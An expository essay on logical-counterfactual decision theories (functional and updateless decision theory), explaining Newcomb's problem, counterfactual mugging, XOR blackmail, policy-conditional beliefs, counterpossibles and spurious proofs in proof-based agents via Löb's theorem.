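# Where beliefs about the correlation between an agent's policy and its environment come from in logical-counterfactual decision theories

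## How these theories choose a policy

In nearly every decision theory, an agent uses its beliefs and preferences to estimate how good the results of each option would be on average, then takes the option with the highest estimate. The theories differ over what "would be" means. In the logical-counterfactual decision theories, a family that took shape around 2009, the agent treats its choice as the output of an algorithm and asks what the world would be like if that algorithm returned one output or another. The main members are functional decision theory and updateless decision theory. They differ from older theories when something else in the world, such as a copy of the agent or a person who predicts it, behaves in line with the same algorithm. The agent then needs beliefs about what that other thing would do under each output. How to use those beliefs is much clearer than where they should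 come from.

### Newcomb's problem and the exact copy

William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes it as follows. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose past predictions were correct 99% of the time filled the boxes and left before the agent chooses. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box.

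People who one-box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who two-box nearly always leave with $1,000, which looks like an excellent reason to one-box. But the million is already either in the box or not, and in both cases taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking two boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

The second problem is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use two identical deterministic agents who each know that the other is identical. They choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The agent's payoffs are these (the copy's mirror them):

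| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the agent assigns a fixed probability r to the copy cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2r, and defection is worth 3r + (1 − r), or 2r + 1, so defection is better by 1 whatever r is. But the two agents run the same program on the same input, so one cannot cooperate while the other defects. They get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so cooperation is better. The dispute is over whether the agent may hold r fixed while varying her own choice.

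### One formula with one disputed factor

An *action* is something the agent does at a particular moment, such as taking one box. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With two possible observations and two actions, there are four policies. In Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so choosing an action is equivalent to choosing a policy. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and here it can be measured in dollars. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

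*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a companion paper on functional decision theory, has the clearest notation for comparing the theories. Let a be an action, s a possible state of the world, and u(a, s) the utility of doing a in state s. The sums run over all states.

- Evidential decision theory: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)
- Causal decision theory: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) × u(a, s)
- Functional decision theory: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

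All three lines have the same utilities and the same rule, which is to pick the action with the largest sum. They differ only in the first factor, the probability of a state given the option. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with a remark from the philosopher James Joyce that decision theories differ only on the epistemic standpoint from which to evaluate an action, not on what is valuable.

In the evidential formula, P(s | a) is an ordinary conditional probability, the probability the agent would assign to s if she learned that she does a. In Newcomb's problem, learning that she one-boxes would make her 99% confident that the box is full, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. Learning that she two-boxes would make her only 1% confident that it is full, so two-boxing is worth $11,000 and she takes one box.

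The causal formula treats the action as an intervention rather than as something the agent learns. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes and effects as a diagram of variables joined by arrows. To compute do(Act = a), the agent sets the variable for her action to a, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. The contents of box B are not downstream of her action, so the chance that the box is full is the same whether she takes one box or two, and two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher.

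The functional formula keeps Pearl's operation but applies it to a different variable. *Cheating Death in Damascus* summarizes the change as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The variable, FDT(P, G), stands for the output of the agent's own decision procedure when it runs on her probabilities P and her diagram G, which now shows logical as well as causal dependence. Her action depends on that output, and so does the prediction, because the predictor worked out what the procedure would return. When she supposes that the procedure returns "two-box", she therefore also supposes a different prediction. She calculates the same expected values as the evidential agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she takes one box. In the dilemma against a copy, supposing a different output changes both players' choices.

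Functional and evidential decision theory recommend different actions in a case called XOR blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter arrives. An evidential agent treats paying as proof that the house is sound and refusing as proof that it is infested, so she compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. A functional agent refuses, because the termites do not depend on what her decision procedure returns. Their probability is the same whether she supposes that it returns paying or refusing, so paying would only lose her $1,000.

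All three theories recommend the same action in ordinary cases, where an agent's action correlates with other events only because it causes them. Their recommendations differ when someone predicts the agent or runs a copy of her. The dispute between them is partly about what it takes to be rational. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by how well its followers do, while *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical response to their paper, defends two-boxing even in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and most two-boxers find only the $1,000.

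### Choosing before the observation

So far, the agent has been choosing an action. Updateless decision theory makes a second change, which matters when the agent learns something before she acts.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

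An agent who updates on what she sees will refuse to pay once the coin has landed heads, because the $10,000 is out of reach and paying would leave her $100 poorer. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) presents a version of the problem as a short program, in which the agent starts with $100. With a perfect predictor, the policy "pay on heads" leaves her with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. The policy "refuse on heads" leaves her with $100 either way. If she compares the policies using the beliefs she held before the toss, paying is better, so she pays even after seeing heads.

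Soares and Fallenstein call a decision theory *updateless* when the agent picks a policy in this way, before she updates on her observations. They list this as the first of two ideas behind updateless decision theory. The second, which functional decision theory also uses, is that the agent evaluates an option by supposing that her algorithm has a different output, rather than that her body moves differently.

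Dai's first version, now called UDT1, did not update on its input but still chose an output only for the input it received. His revision, UDT1.1, compares complete policies, which helps when copies of an agent must coordinate. For example, two copies receive the numbers 1 and 2, each must answer "A" or "B", and they win only if their answers differ. A copy that considers only its own input has no reason to prefer either letter, and neither does the other copy, so both may well answer "A". An agent that compares whole policies sees that "A on 1, B on 2" beats "A on both". Both copies run the same comparison and break ties the same way, so they choose the same policy and win.

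McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the revised rule in exact form. The agent represents the world as a list of programs it might be, and E is one way for all of those programs to run. For each policy f,

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every possible E, U(E) is the agent's utility for the world's running that way, and M(f, E) is the probability that the world would run that way if the agent's algorithm implemented f. The agent finds the f with the highest total and then does whatever f prescribes for the input that arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise prefer a version of their own theory that ranges over policies, though they present the simpler one for actions because the difference does not affect their examples.

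M(f, E) takes the place of the earlier term P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)). Each is a *policy-conditional belief*, the probability an agent gives to an outcome supposing that it follows a certain policy.

### Why the option is a statement about a program

Dai asks the reader to take the position of an AI that has access to its own source code S and receives an input X. The question he poses is what follows from S returning Y on input X, as against returning Z. This is an odd way to describe a choice, and the reason for it is that a physical act happens in one place, whereas a fact about what a program returns holds wherever anyone runs it. If the world contains two computers running S on X, the supposition "S returns Y on X" covers both. Dai extends the point to a differently written program S′ that always gives the same output as S: whatever S returns, S′ returns too. (How an agent could tell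 that some lump of matter elsewhere is running an equivalent program is a further question.)

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with pocket calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if no signal passes between them. They argue that imagining an agent's action changing while an accurate prediction of it stays the same is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for that sum while the sum is still 7336.

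Like the sum, what S returns on X is a matter of logic, which makes the approach awkward. If S in fact returns "one-box", then "S returns two-box" is a contradiction, just as "6288 + 1048 = 3159" is. Ordinary probability theory assigns contradictions a probability of zero. A conditional probability P(B | A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so it is undefined when P(A) is zero. An agent who could see every logical consequence of her source code would know which option she takes, and would have no probabilities conditional on her taking any other.

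Real reasoners do not see every logical consequence of what they know. Someone who has never computed the trillionth digit of pi can sensibly give each possible digit a probability of one tenth, even though the answer is already fixed. This uncertainty about statements that logic or computation already settles is called *logical uncertainty*. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent who is still deliberating can be similarly uncertain about what her own program returns. Each option can then have a probability above zero, so it makes sense for her to ask what else is likely to be true given each one.

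The agent needs logical uncertainty, but that isn't enough. It can't infer from a probability of 0.3 for "S returns two-box" whether box B is full if S returns two-box. It also needs to know how the two statements are related. Dai used a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that "somehow" produces the required beliefs, and described the treatment of logical uncertainty as an open problem. McAllister's M is the same subroutine written as a mathematical function. Whoever builds the agent has to provide M, and McAllister requires only that, for each option, the probabilities be non-negative and sum to one. Yudkowsky and Soares instead require the diagram G as an input, but concede that nobody yet knows how to construct it in general.

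### Newcomb's problem with unknowns

How much hangs on these beliefs becomes clear if Newcomb's problem is worked without assuming their values. Let p be the probability that box B is full on the supposition that the agent one-boxes, and q the probability that it is full on the supposition that she two-boxes. Then

- one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × p
- two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000 × q

One-boxing is better exactly when 1,000,000 × (p − q) is greater than 1,000, that is, when p − q exceeds 0.001. Only the difference between the two probabilities matters, not how high they are. An agent who thinks the box is almost certainly empty should still one-box if doing so would raise the chance of a million by 0.2 percentage points. If the contents don't vary with her choice, she should two-box, even if she is sure the box is full.

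The threshold is low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, and the agent bases p and q on that accuracy, anything above 50.05% is enough. The threshold is higher in other problems. In counterfactual mugging, p and q are the probabilities that the predictor expects payment, given that the agent's policy is to pay and given that it is to refuse. Paying wins when p − q exceeds 0.01. In the dilemma with a copy, p and q are the probabilities that the other player cooperates, given that the agent cooperates and given that she defects. Cooperation is worth 2p and defection 1 + 2q, so p − q must exceed 0.5. If the opponent matches her choice 90% of the time, the difference is 0.8 and she should cooperate. If the opponent matches it 70% of the time, the difference is 0.4 and she should defect. A moderate error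 about the dependence could therefore easily reverse the choice in the dilemma, but would do little harm in the usual version of Newcomb's problem.

The agent also can't read p and q off the predictor's record. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a predictor who looks only at eye colour. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, so the predictor leaves box B empty for anyone with blue eyes, and a blue-eyed functional agent knows this. The predictor is right about blue-eyed people 99% of the time, as in the original story. But her prediction doesn't depend on what the agent's procedure would return, so the agent sets p equal to q and takes both boxes. In the original story, the same agent sets p at 0.99 and q at 0.01 and takes one box. A causal decision theorist who accepts all the facts of the original story still sets p equal to q and takes both. Both agents do the arithmetic correctly,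 because the formula takes p and q as inputs and doesn't constrain how far apart they should be.

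## What the theories leave unexplained

The blue-eyed agent and the ordinary Newcomb agent get different values for p and q because readers of the two stories know how each predictor works. Outside a thought experiment, an agent has to work out the values from what she knows. Neither functional nor updateless decision theory includes a procedure for doing this.

### The missing input

Yudkowsky and Soares first try a formula with an operator called "true", which would take a logical sentence and adjust the agent's probabilities to represent a scenario in which it holds. Their example is the probability that the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. An agent could use the operator to suppose that her procedure returns "two-box" and calculate the chance that box B is full. But they say they don't know how to define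 it. They use the diagram G instead, because Pearl's "do" operation works on any diagram that accurately records how a change in one logical fact would affect everything else.

This moves the problem into G. The arrows in G stand for *subjunctive dependence*, Yudkowsky and Soares's name for the relation between two things that would vary together if the output of a shared function were different, whether or not one causes the other. Pearl has explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable treatment for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and are not sure that Pearl's framework can accommodate one. They call developing such a treatment "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory".

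Pearl's methods don't carry over directly. A gardener can find out whether a sprinkler wets the grass by turning it on some days and off on others. She can also learn a good deal by watching, because the sprinkler, the rain and the grass all vary from day to day. But program S returns the same thing on input X every day and on every computer, so no one can observe cases in which its output differs. No one can make S return something else as an experiment either, because editing the code produces a different program.

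Dai's version has the same gap, but in the "mathematical intuition" module that supplies its probabilities. In his program for counterfactual mugging in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the heads branch simply subtracts $100 from the balance if S returns "give $100". The tails branch calls a separate function that predicts S, but Dai doesn't show that function's code. The agent is supposed to examine the function and judge its accuracy. Dai writes that the agent pays, assuming the module assigns a sufficiently higher probability to a prediction of payment when S returns "give $100".

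With the figures from the last section, "sufficiently" means by more than 0.01. If the module returned the same probability for both outputs, an agent with the same utilities and the same picture of the world would refuse. Whoever writes the module can therefore get either answer without violating the formula. Later experience won't correct a bad module in McAllister's formulation, because the agent does all her expected-utility calculations before any input arrives.

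Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, objects to treating these probabilities as given. He describes them as "nothing but a collection of counterfactual statements", so taking them for granted would ignore the problem a decision theory has to solve. Topper thinks it makes no difference whether an agent asks before or after choosing what another choice would bring, since either way she supposes that a deterministic function returns something it doesn't. But before choosing, she doesn't know that the supposition is false, which greatly affects how she might answer.

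### Reading the belief as a conditional probability

A policy-conditional belief could be either a conditional or a counterfactual. The discussion beneath *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, a post by the researcher Jessica Taylor, distinguishes the two with a pair of sentences like these. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did" is a conditional, and it is almost certainly true because somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is a counterfactual, and it is true only if a second assassin was waiting. If the belief is read as a conditional, p is the probability that box B is full given that S returns "one-box", in the same sense as the probability of rain given a falling barometer.

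Conditioning on an action has the advantage that everyone knows how to calculate a conditional probability, but that probability is undefined when the action has probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an evidential agent, Eve, who is certain that she will two-box. She can't condition on one-boxing, so she never evaluates it, and she two-boxes whatever she believes about the predictor. Had she been certain of one-boxing, she would have one-boxed, so either belief would make itself true. They credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the general point that extreme enough starting beliefs can make such an agent do anything. For example, if Eve is certain that she will take a $1 bill over a $100 bill, she takes the $1. Choosing between policies doesn't help, because a policy she is certain not to adopt also has probability zero.

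Some methods define probabilities conditional on something that has probability zero. *The Probability of a Possibility* (1993) uses a sequence of probability functions, ordered from the most to the least possible circumstances. If the first function gives the condition probability zero, the agent moves down the sequence to one that gives it a positive probability. But the method allows any sequence, so two agents with the same ordinary beliefs could have different second functions and therefore different values of p, and the method gives no reason to prefer either. It also requires the condition to be possible in some circumstances, and if S in fact returns "one-box", there are no circumstances in which S could return "two-box".

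The other remedy is to keep the agent unsure of what she will do. Soares and Fallenstein consider this and call it unsatisfactory. Logical uncertainty makes it less artificial than it sounds, and it gives p a value. But that value comes straight from the agent's prior, the beliefs she started with. Take two agents who each think there is a 98% chance that they will two-box:

| | First agent | Second agent |
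|---|---|---|
| One-boxes, box full | 1.98% | 0.02% |
| One-boxes, box empty | 0.02% | 1.98% |
| Two-boxes, box full | 0.98% | 0.98% |
| Two-boxes, box empty | 97.02% | 97.02% |

Both agents have q = 0.01, so both value two-boxing at $11,000. The first has p = 0.99, so she values one-boxing at $990,000 and takes one box. The second has p = 0.01, so she values one-boxing at $10,000 and takes both. They disagree only about how to divide the 2% probability they each give to one-boxing, which neither expects to do. Both columns obey the laws of probability.

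An agent's prior about her own choice can also be self-fulfilling even if she isn't certain of anything. In what Yudkowsky and Soares call the cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she nearly always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence of a cosmic ray, which makes it worth −$900, so she takes the $1. If she instead believes that she nearly always takes the $100, taking the $1 would be strong evidence of a cosmic ray and worth −$999, so she takes the $100, and in both cases her belief about herself is correct.

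Soares and Fallenstein conclude from a similar example that undefined probabilities are not the main problem. Even a well-defined conditional can reflect what might lead an agent to take an action, which has no bearing on what she would get by taking it.

### Reading the belief as a logical counterfactual

On the other reading, p is the chance that the box *would be* full if S returned "one-box". That conditional is a *logical counterfactual*, which states what would be true if an algorithm returned an output that may be logically impossible for it to return. If S actually returns something else, the conditional is also a *counterpossible*, the philosophers' term for any conditional whose "if" part is impossible.

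The counterfactual reading allows an agent to ignore a correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion problem to show why she might need to. In this problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and survival $1,000,000. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper noticed that the same table of probabilities describes Newcomb's problem, with "has the lesion" in place of "predisposed to two-box", "cancer" in place of "predicted to two-box" and "dead" in place of "box empty". An evidential agent therefore refrains from smoking for the same reason that she one-boxes, while a functional agent one-boxes but smokes.

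Since the probabilities are identical, the functional agent must treat the two cases differently because of her diagram, which has an arrow from the output of her procedure to the prediction but none from that output to the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares think the lesion problem is badly confused and want philosophers to drop it, partly because a population of evidential agents would contain no smokers and so no correlation. The renaming still shows that, on the counterfactual reading, even complete knowledge of which things go together isn't enough to determine p − q. The agent also needs to know which correlations to preserve when she supposes a different output.

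Yudkowsky and Soares answer that when an agent supposes a different output from her procedure, she should also change whatever subjunctively depends on that output, and leave everything else as it is. They argue that causal agents preserve too few correlations and evidential agents too many. Their answer rules out a lot of bad reasoning, but it doesn't tell the agent how to identify what depends on the output. To apply it, she must already know whether the prediction would have been different if her procedure had returned something else, which is more or less what she was trying to find out. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can "for the moment bracket" how she would know this.

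It is difficult to suppose that one logical fact is different while keeping all the others fixed. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 3159. If adding one more still made the total one larger, 6288 + 1049 would be 3160. If every other sum stayed the same, it would be 7337. Keeping both the rule and the other sums leads to a contradiction, and the supposition alone doesn't determine which to give up.

The same thing happens with programs. Suppose that S estimates the value of each option and prints the name of the one with the higher estimate. It gets $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so it prints "one-box". Now imagine that it prints "two-box" instead. The estimates could be different, or they could be the same with only the last line changed. If the predictor ran the whole program, her prediction changes either way. But if she only worked out the estimates and assumed that the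 agent would take the better option, her prediction changes only in the first case. So q could be close to 0 or close to 1, depending on where in the program the agent imagines the change.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the functional decision theory paper for a journal, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible and never explain how to compute the probability of an outcome under that supposition. He also wonders why they didn't pick a possible supposition. In one of his examples, the procedure really returns B in one decision problem and B′ in a different one. He asks whether it still returns B′ in the second when the agent supposes that it returns A in the first. If it doesn't, she may choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

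Schwarz also doubts that the agent's degrees of belief are still probabilities when she supposes that her procedure returns the wrong output. The agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the procedure doesn't return that output. She therefore gives probability 1 to the axioms and probability 0 to something that follows from them, which no ordinary probability function allows. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory is covered by a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected-utility maximization from conditions on preference and belief. Schwarz replies that the theorem holds only when supposing something leaves the agent's probabilities coherent.

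Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason about the twin prime conjecture, and that people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them. An agent also needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, mostly about how other people's predictions would change. These are reasonable grounds for optimism, but the example from mathematics doesn't specifically support the counterfactual reading. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, so a mathematician who explores what follows if it is false may just be using ordinary conditional probabilities under logical uncertainty. Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose something they are about to refute, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. If functional agents did the same when supposing that their procedure recommended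 two-boxing, they would accept any conclusion about box B, including both that it was empty and that it contained a million dollars.

### Possible and impossible worlds

In a standard philosophical theory of counterfactuals, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in all the worlds most similar to the actual world among those where A holds. As Berto, French, Priest and colleagues (2018) explain in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, if A is impossible, there are no worlds where A holds, and so none where A holds and B fails. The conditional therefore counts as true for any B.

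The result is useless for a decision theory. If S in fact returns "one-box", then "if S returned two-box, the box would be full" and "if S returned two-box, the box would be empty" are both true. An agent who knew this would give each a probability of 1, so the probabilities would add up to 2 and there would be no sensible way to average over them.

Some philosophers, the vacuists, accept that all counterpossibles are trivially true and try to explain why they don't seem so. Others change the theory. *On Counterpossibles* (Bjerring 2014) uses the example of Thomas Hobbes, who thought he had squared the circle, a task that is impossible. It seems true that his fellow mathematicians would have been surprised if he had done it, but false that sick children in the mountains of Afghanistan would have been thrilled. To account for the difference, many philosophers have proposed adding impossible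 worlds to the theory. The conditional about the mathematicians is then true because they are surprised in the closest impossible worlds where Hobbes succeeds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* distinguishes worlds that couldn't exist from worlds where the laws of logic fail. On the usual assumption that nothing could violate logic, every world of the second kind is also of the first kind, but not the other way round. A world where S returns the wrong output could keep the laws of logic and have strange arithmetic, or keep the axioms of arithmetic and have strange logic. To determine which of these is closer to the actual world, and what the predictor did there, the theory needs an ordering of worlds by similarity, which the agent has to supply herself. Logicians are still working on alternatives, with *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) among the latest.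 But in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Taylor argues that in one sense there couldn't be a good account, because anyone who reasons about an incoherent world for long enough reaches a contradiction.

Pearl had a related objection to Stalnaker and Lewis that applies even when the "if" part of a counterfactual is possible. In *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (Pearl, 1993), he credits Stalnaker with the idea of using probabilities of counterfactuals in expected-utility calculations. But he finds Stalnaker and Lewis's way of selecting the closest worlds too general, because it ignores basic features of causation, such as causes coming before their effects. He argues that adding a diagram of arrows without loops to a person's ordinary beliefs is enough to determine which worlds are closest. This is an advance for causal counterfactuals, since people know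 a lot about what causes what.

### Conditioning or surgery

Proponents of these theories disagree about which reading to develop. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer *surgery* on a diagram. This is Pearl's operation again, in which setting the procedure's output by hand cuts it off from whatever would normally determine it. Dai prefers ordinary conditioning, applied to a distribution that represents uncertainty about logic.

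Dai considers "I" ill-defined in a description of the world, so to condition on his own action he replaces "I do this" with the logical statement "source code X outputs policy Y". Conditioning on that statement requires a distribution that doesn't already treat it as settled. He finds conditioning simpler and more elegant, and he knows of no compelling argument that counterpossible reasoning should look like causal reasoning. He grants that conditioning has unsolved problems and is glad for others to pursue the graphs. He also mentions that updateless decision theory started out with conditioning, which explains his attachment to the approach but isn't an argument for it.

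Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out doing without a diagram. They report that some functional decision theorists hope to avoid it by defining conditional probabilities that work for false logical sentences. Nobody has such a definition, so Yudkowsky and Soares require the diagram.

Their examples against evidential decision theory are weaker objections to Dai's proposal. In XOR blackmail, the evidential agent pays because she has already seen the letter, whereas an updateless agent compares policies before any letter arrives. If the chance of termites is t and her policy is to pay, the letter comes only when the house is sound, and she loses 1,000,000 × t + 1,000 × (1 − t) on average. If her policy is to refuse, she loses 1,000,000 × t on average. So she refuses, using only conditional probabilities, provided her prior treats the termites as unrelated to her policy. Dai's proposal also avoids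 the cosmic ray problem. The ray interferes with what her body does, but Dai conditions on what her source code outputs, and learning that the code outputs "take $100" is no evidence of a ray.

Conditioning faces a harder case when the agent knows how she decides. Suppose she knows that S always returns the option it estimates to be better. If she then learns that S returns "two-box", she should infer that S estimated two-boxing to be better. One explanation is that the predictor is less reliable than she thought, in which case the box may well be full. Her q goes up, and two-boxing looks better than it should, because she has treated her choice as evidence about the reasons for it. Surgery prevents this by cutting the link between the output and those reasons. A supporter of conditioning could answer that an agent with a good enough prior would avoid this mistake, but that prior would have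 to contain the distinctions that the diagram was supposed to record.

This seems to be the strongest argument for surgery, but it applies only if someone can tell which arrows lead into the output and which lead out of it. That is fairly obvious in Newcomb's problem, but nobody has a general way to tell for an arbitrary pair of logical facts.

### A belief that experience never tests

An agent with a bad value of p may never notice. Suppose an agent in the original Newcomb's problem has p = q = 0.01, so she thinks there is a 1% chance that box B is full, whatever her policy. One-boxing is then worth $10,000 to her and two-boxing $11,000, so she takes both boxes. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, foresaw this and left box B empty. She opens it and finds it empty, as she expected.

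If she plays a hundred times against predictors of this kind, she should find the million about once, as she expected, and win about $1.1 million in total. An agent with p = 0.99 and q = 0.01 who plays the same predictors takes one box every time and wins about $99 million. Yet the first agent has made no false forecast about anything she has seen. Each round gives her evidence about q, which she has right, but not about p, because she never one-boxes. Offering her a bet that the box is full, to be called off if she two-boxes, wouldn't expose the error either, because the bet would be called off every time.

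Neither reading of p helps her. If p is a conditional probability, it rests on a shrinking share of her beliefs as she grows more confident that she will two-box, and it becomes undefined if she is ever certain. If p is a logical counterfactual, she has a diagram with no arrow from her procedure to the prediction. A hundred empty boxes fit that diagram about as well as they fit the correct one, because her procedure returned "two-box" every time.

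An agent can learn about p from other players' results only if she already thinks that the prediction depends on her policy in the way it depends on theirs. The blue-eyed agent of *Cheating Death in Damascus* could watch brown-eyed one-boxers walk away rich, and she would still be right to take both boxes.

The successful agent is in the same position with respect to q. Suppose she unknowingly faces a careless predictor who fills the box 99% of the time regardless of who is playing. She one-boxes, finds the million about as often as she expected, and forgoes an extra $1,000 in every round.

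## Deriving the consequences of a policy by proof

An agent that knew exactly how its environment worked might be able to deduce p and q instead of being given them. Suppose the environment is a computer program, and the agent has the source code of both that program and itself. The agent can then look for a mathematical proof of what the environment returns if the agent returns a certain action. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev turned this idea into an algorithm in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), building on work by Nesov, Dai and Yudkowsky. The algorithm was the first formal version of *proof-based updateless decision theory*.

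### Newcomb's problem as a program

In Slepnev's setup, a program called world() takes no input and returns the agent's utility. It calls a second program, agent(), which returns an action. Both programs are deterministic. The agent searches through proofs up to some fixed length for statements of the form "if agent() returns a, then world() returns u". It then returns the action paired with the largest u it found.

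For Newcomb's problem, world() does the following:

1. It puts $1,000 in box A.
2. It runs agent(). If the result is "one-box", it puts $1,000,000 in box B. Otherwise it leaves box B empty.
3. It runs agent() again. If the result is "one-box", it returns the contents of box B. Otherwise it returns the contents of both boxes.

Step 2 is the prediction and step 3 is the choice. Both steps run the same program, so if agent() returns "one-box", the prediction and the choice are both "one-box", box B is full, and world() returns 1,000,000. If agent() returns "two-box", box B is empty and world() returns 1,000. The proofs of these two statements are short and don't require analyzing the agent's own code. The agent finds them and one-boxes.

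Here p is 1 and q is 0, without anyone having drawn an arrow from the choice to the prediction. The dependence follows because the world runs the same program twice. It would also follow if the predictor ran a differently written program, as long as the agent could prove that the two programs always return the same output. This partly answers the question of how an agent could recognize its own copies. As Nesov emphasizes in *Controlling Constant Programs*, the world program has no parameter for the agent's action, so the agent has to infer how the world program's output depends on what it does.

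All but one of the agent's suppositions about what it will do are false, and false suppositions caused trouble for logical counterfactuals. The "if" in these proofs is the *material conditional* of logic, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If the agent one-boxes, then "if agent() returns two-box, world() returns a trillion" is true simply because agent() doesn't return "two-box". A system that could prove that the agent one-boxes could prove that statement too. Slepnev explains why this doesn't mislead his agent. If the agent found a proof that two-boxing pays a trillion, it would two-box and not get a trillion, so the proved statement would be false. The agent therefore won't find such a proof if the proof system never proves anything false.

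A reader of Slepnev's post noticed a limit to this argument. Suppose the agent proves that returning 1 yields 5 and that returning 2 yields 1,000. It returns 2 and gets 1,000, as it expected. The statement that returning 1 yields 5 is also true, but only because the agent didn't return 1, so the argument doesn't show that the agent would have got 5 if it had.

### The choice between $5 and $10

Slepnev's agent compares all the proofs it finds. A small change to how it uses them is disastrous, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show with an agent that has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Call the agent's program A and the universe's program U. U returns 10 if A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5. A spends a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form

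"if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"

in which x is greater than y. If it finds one, it returns 5. If it doesn't, it returns 10. This looks reasonable, because $10 is obviously better and one would expect the search to fail. In fact, if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system that can do ordinary arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. By the theorem, if the system can prove "if P has a proof in the system, then P is true", it can prove P. So the system can prove this about only those statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because proofs are supposed to be reliable. For the same reason, a consistent system can't prove that it is consistent.

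Now let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so the agent returns 5.
3. U returns whatever A returns, so U() = 5 and the first half of P is true.
4. A() = 10 is false, so the second half of P is true too, because a material conditional with a false first part is true.
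5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the two source codes, so the agent's proof system can carry them out. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

(Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, whereas the agent's search has a limit. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length covers this case if the limit is large enough.)

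The proof is valid. The
statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent doesn't take the $10 because it has proved the statement. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, and they call the general problem, which also arises for agents that don't use proofs, *spurious counterfactuals*. Eve, the evidential agent who took $1 over $100, had to start out certain of what she would do, whereas this agent starts with no opinion about its own choice and deduces the bad one. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent needs a long search to find the proof.

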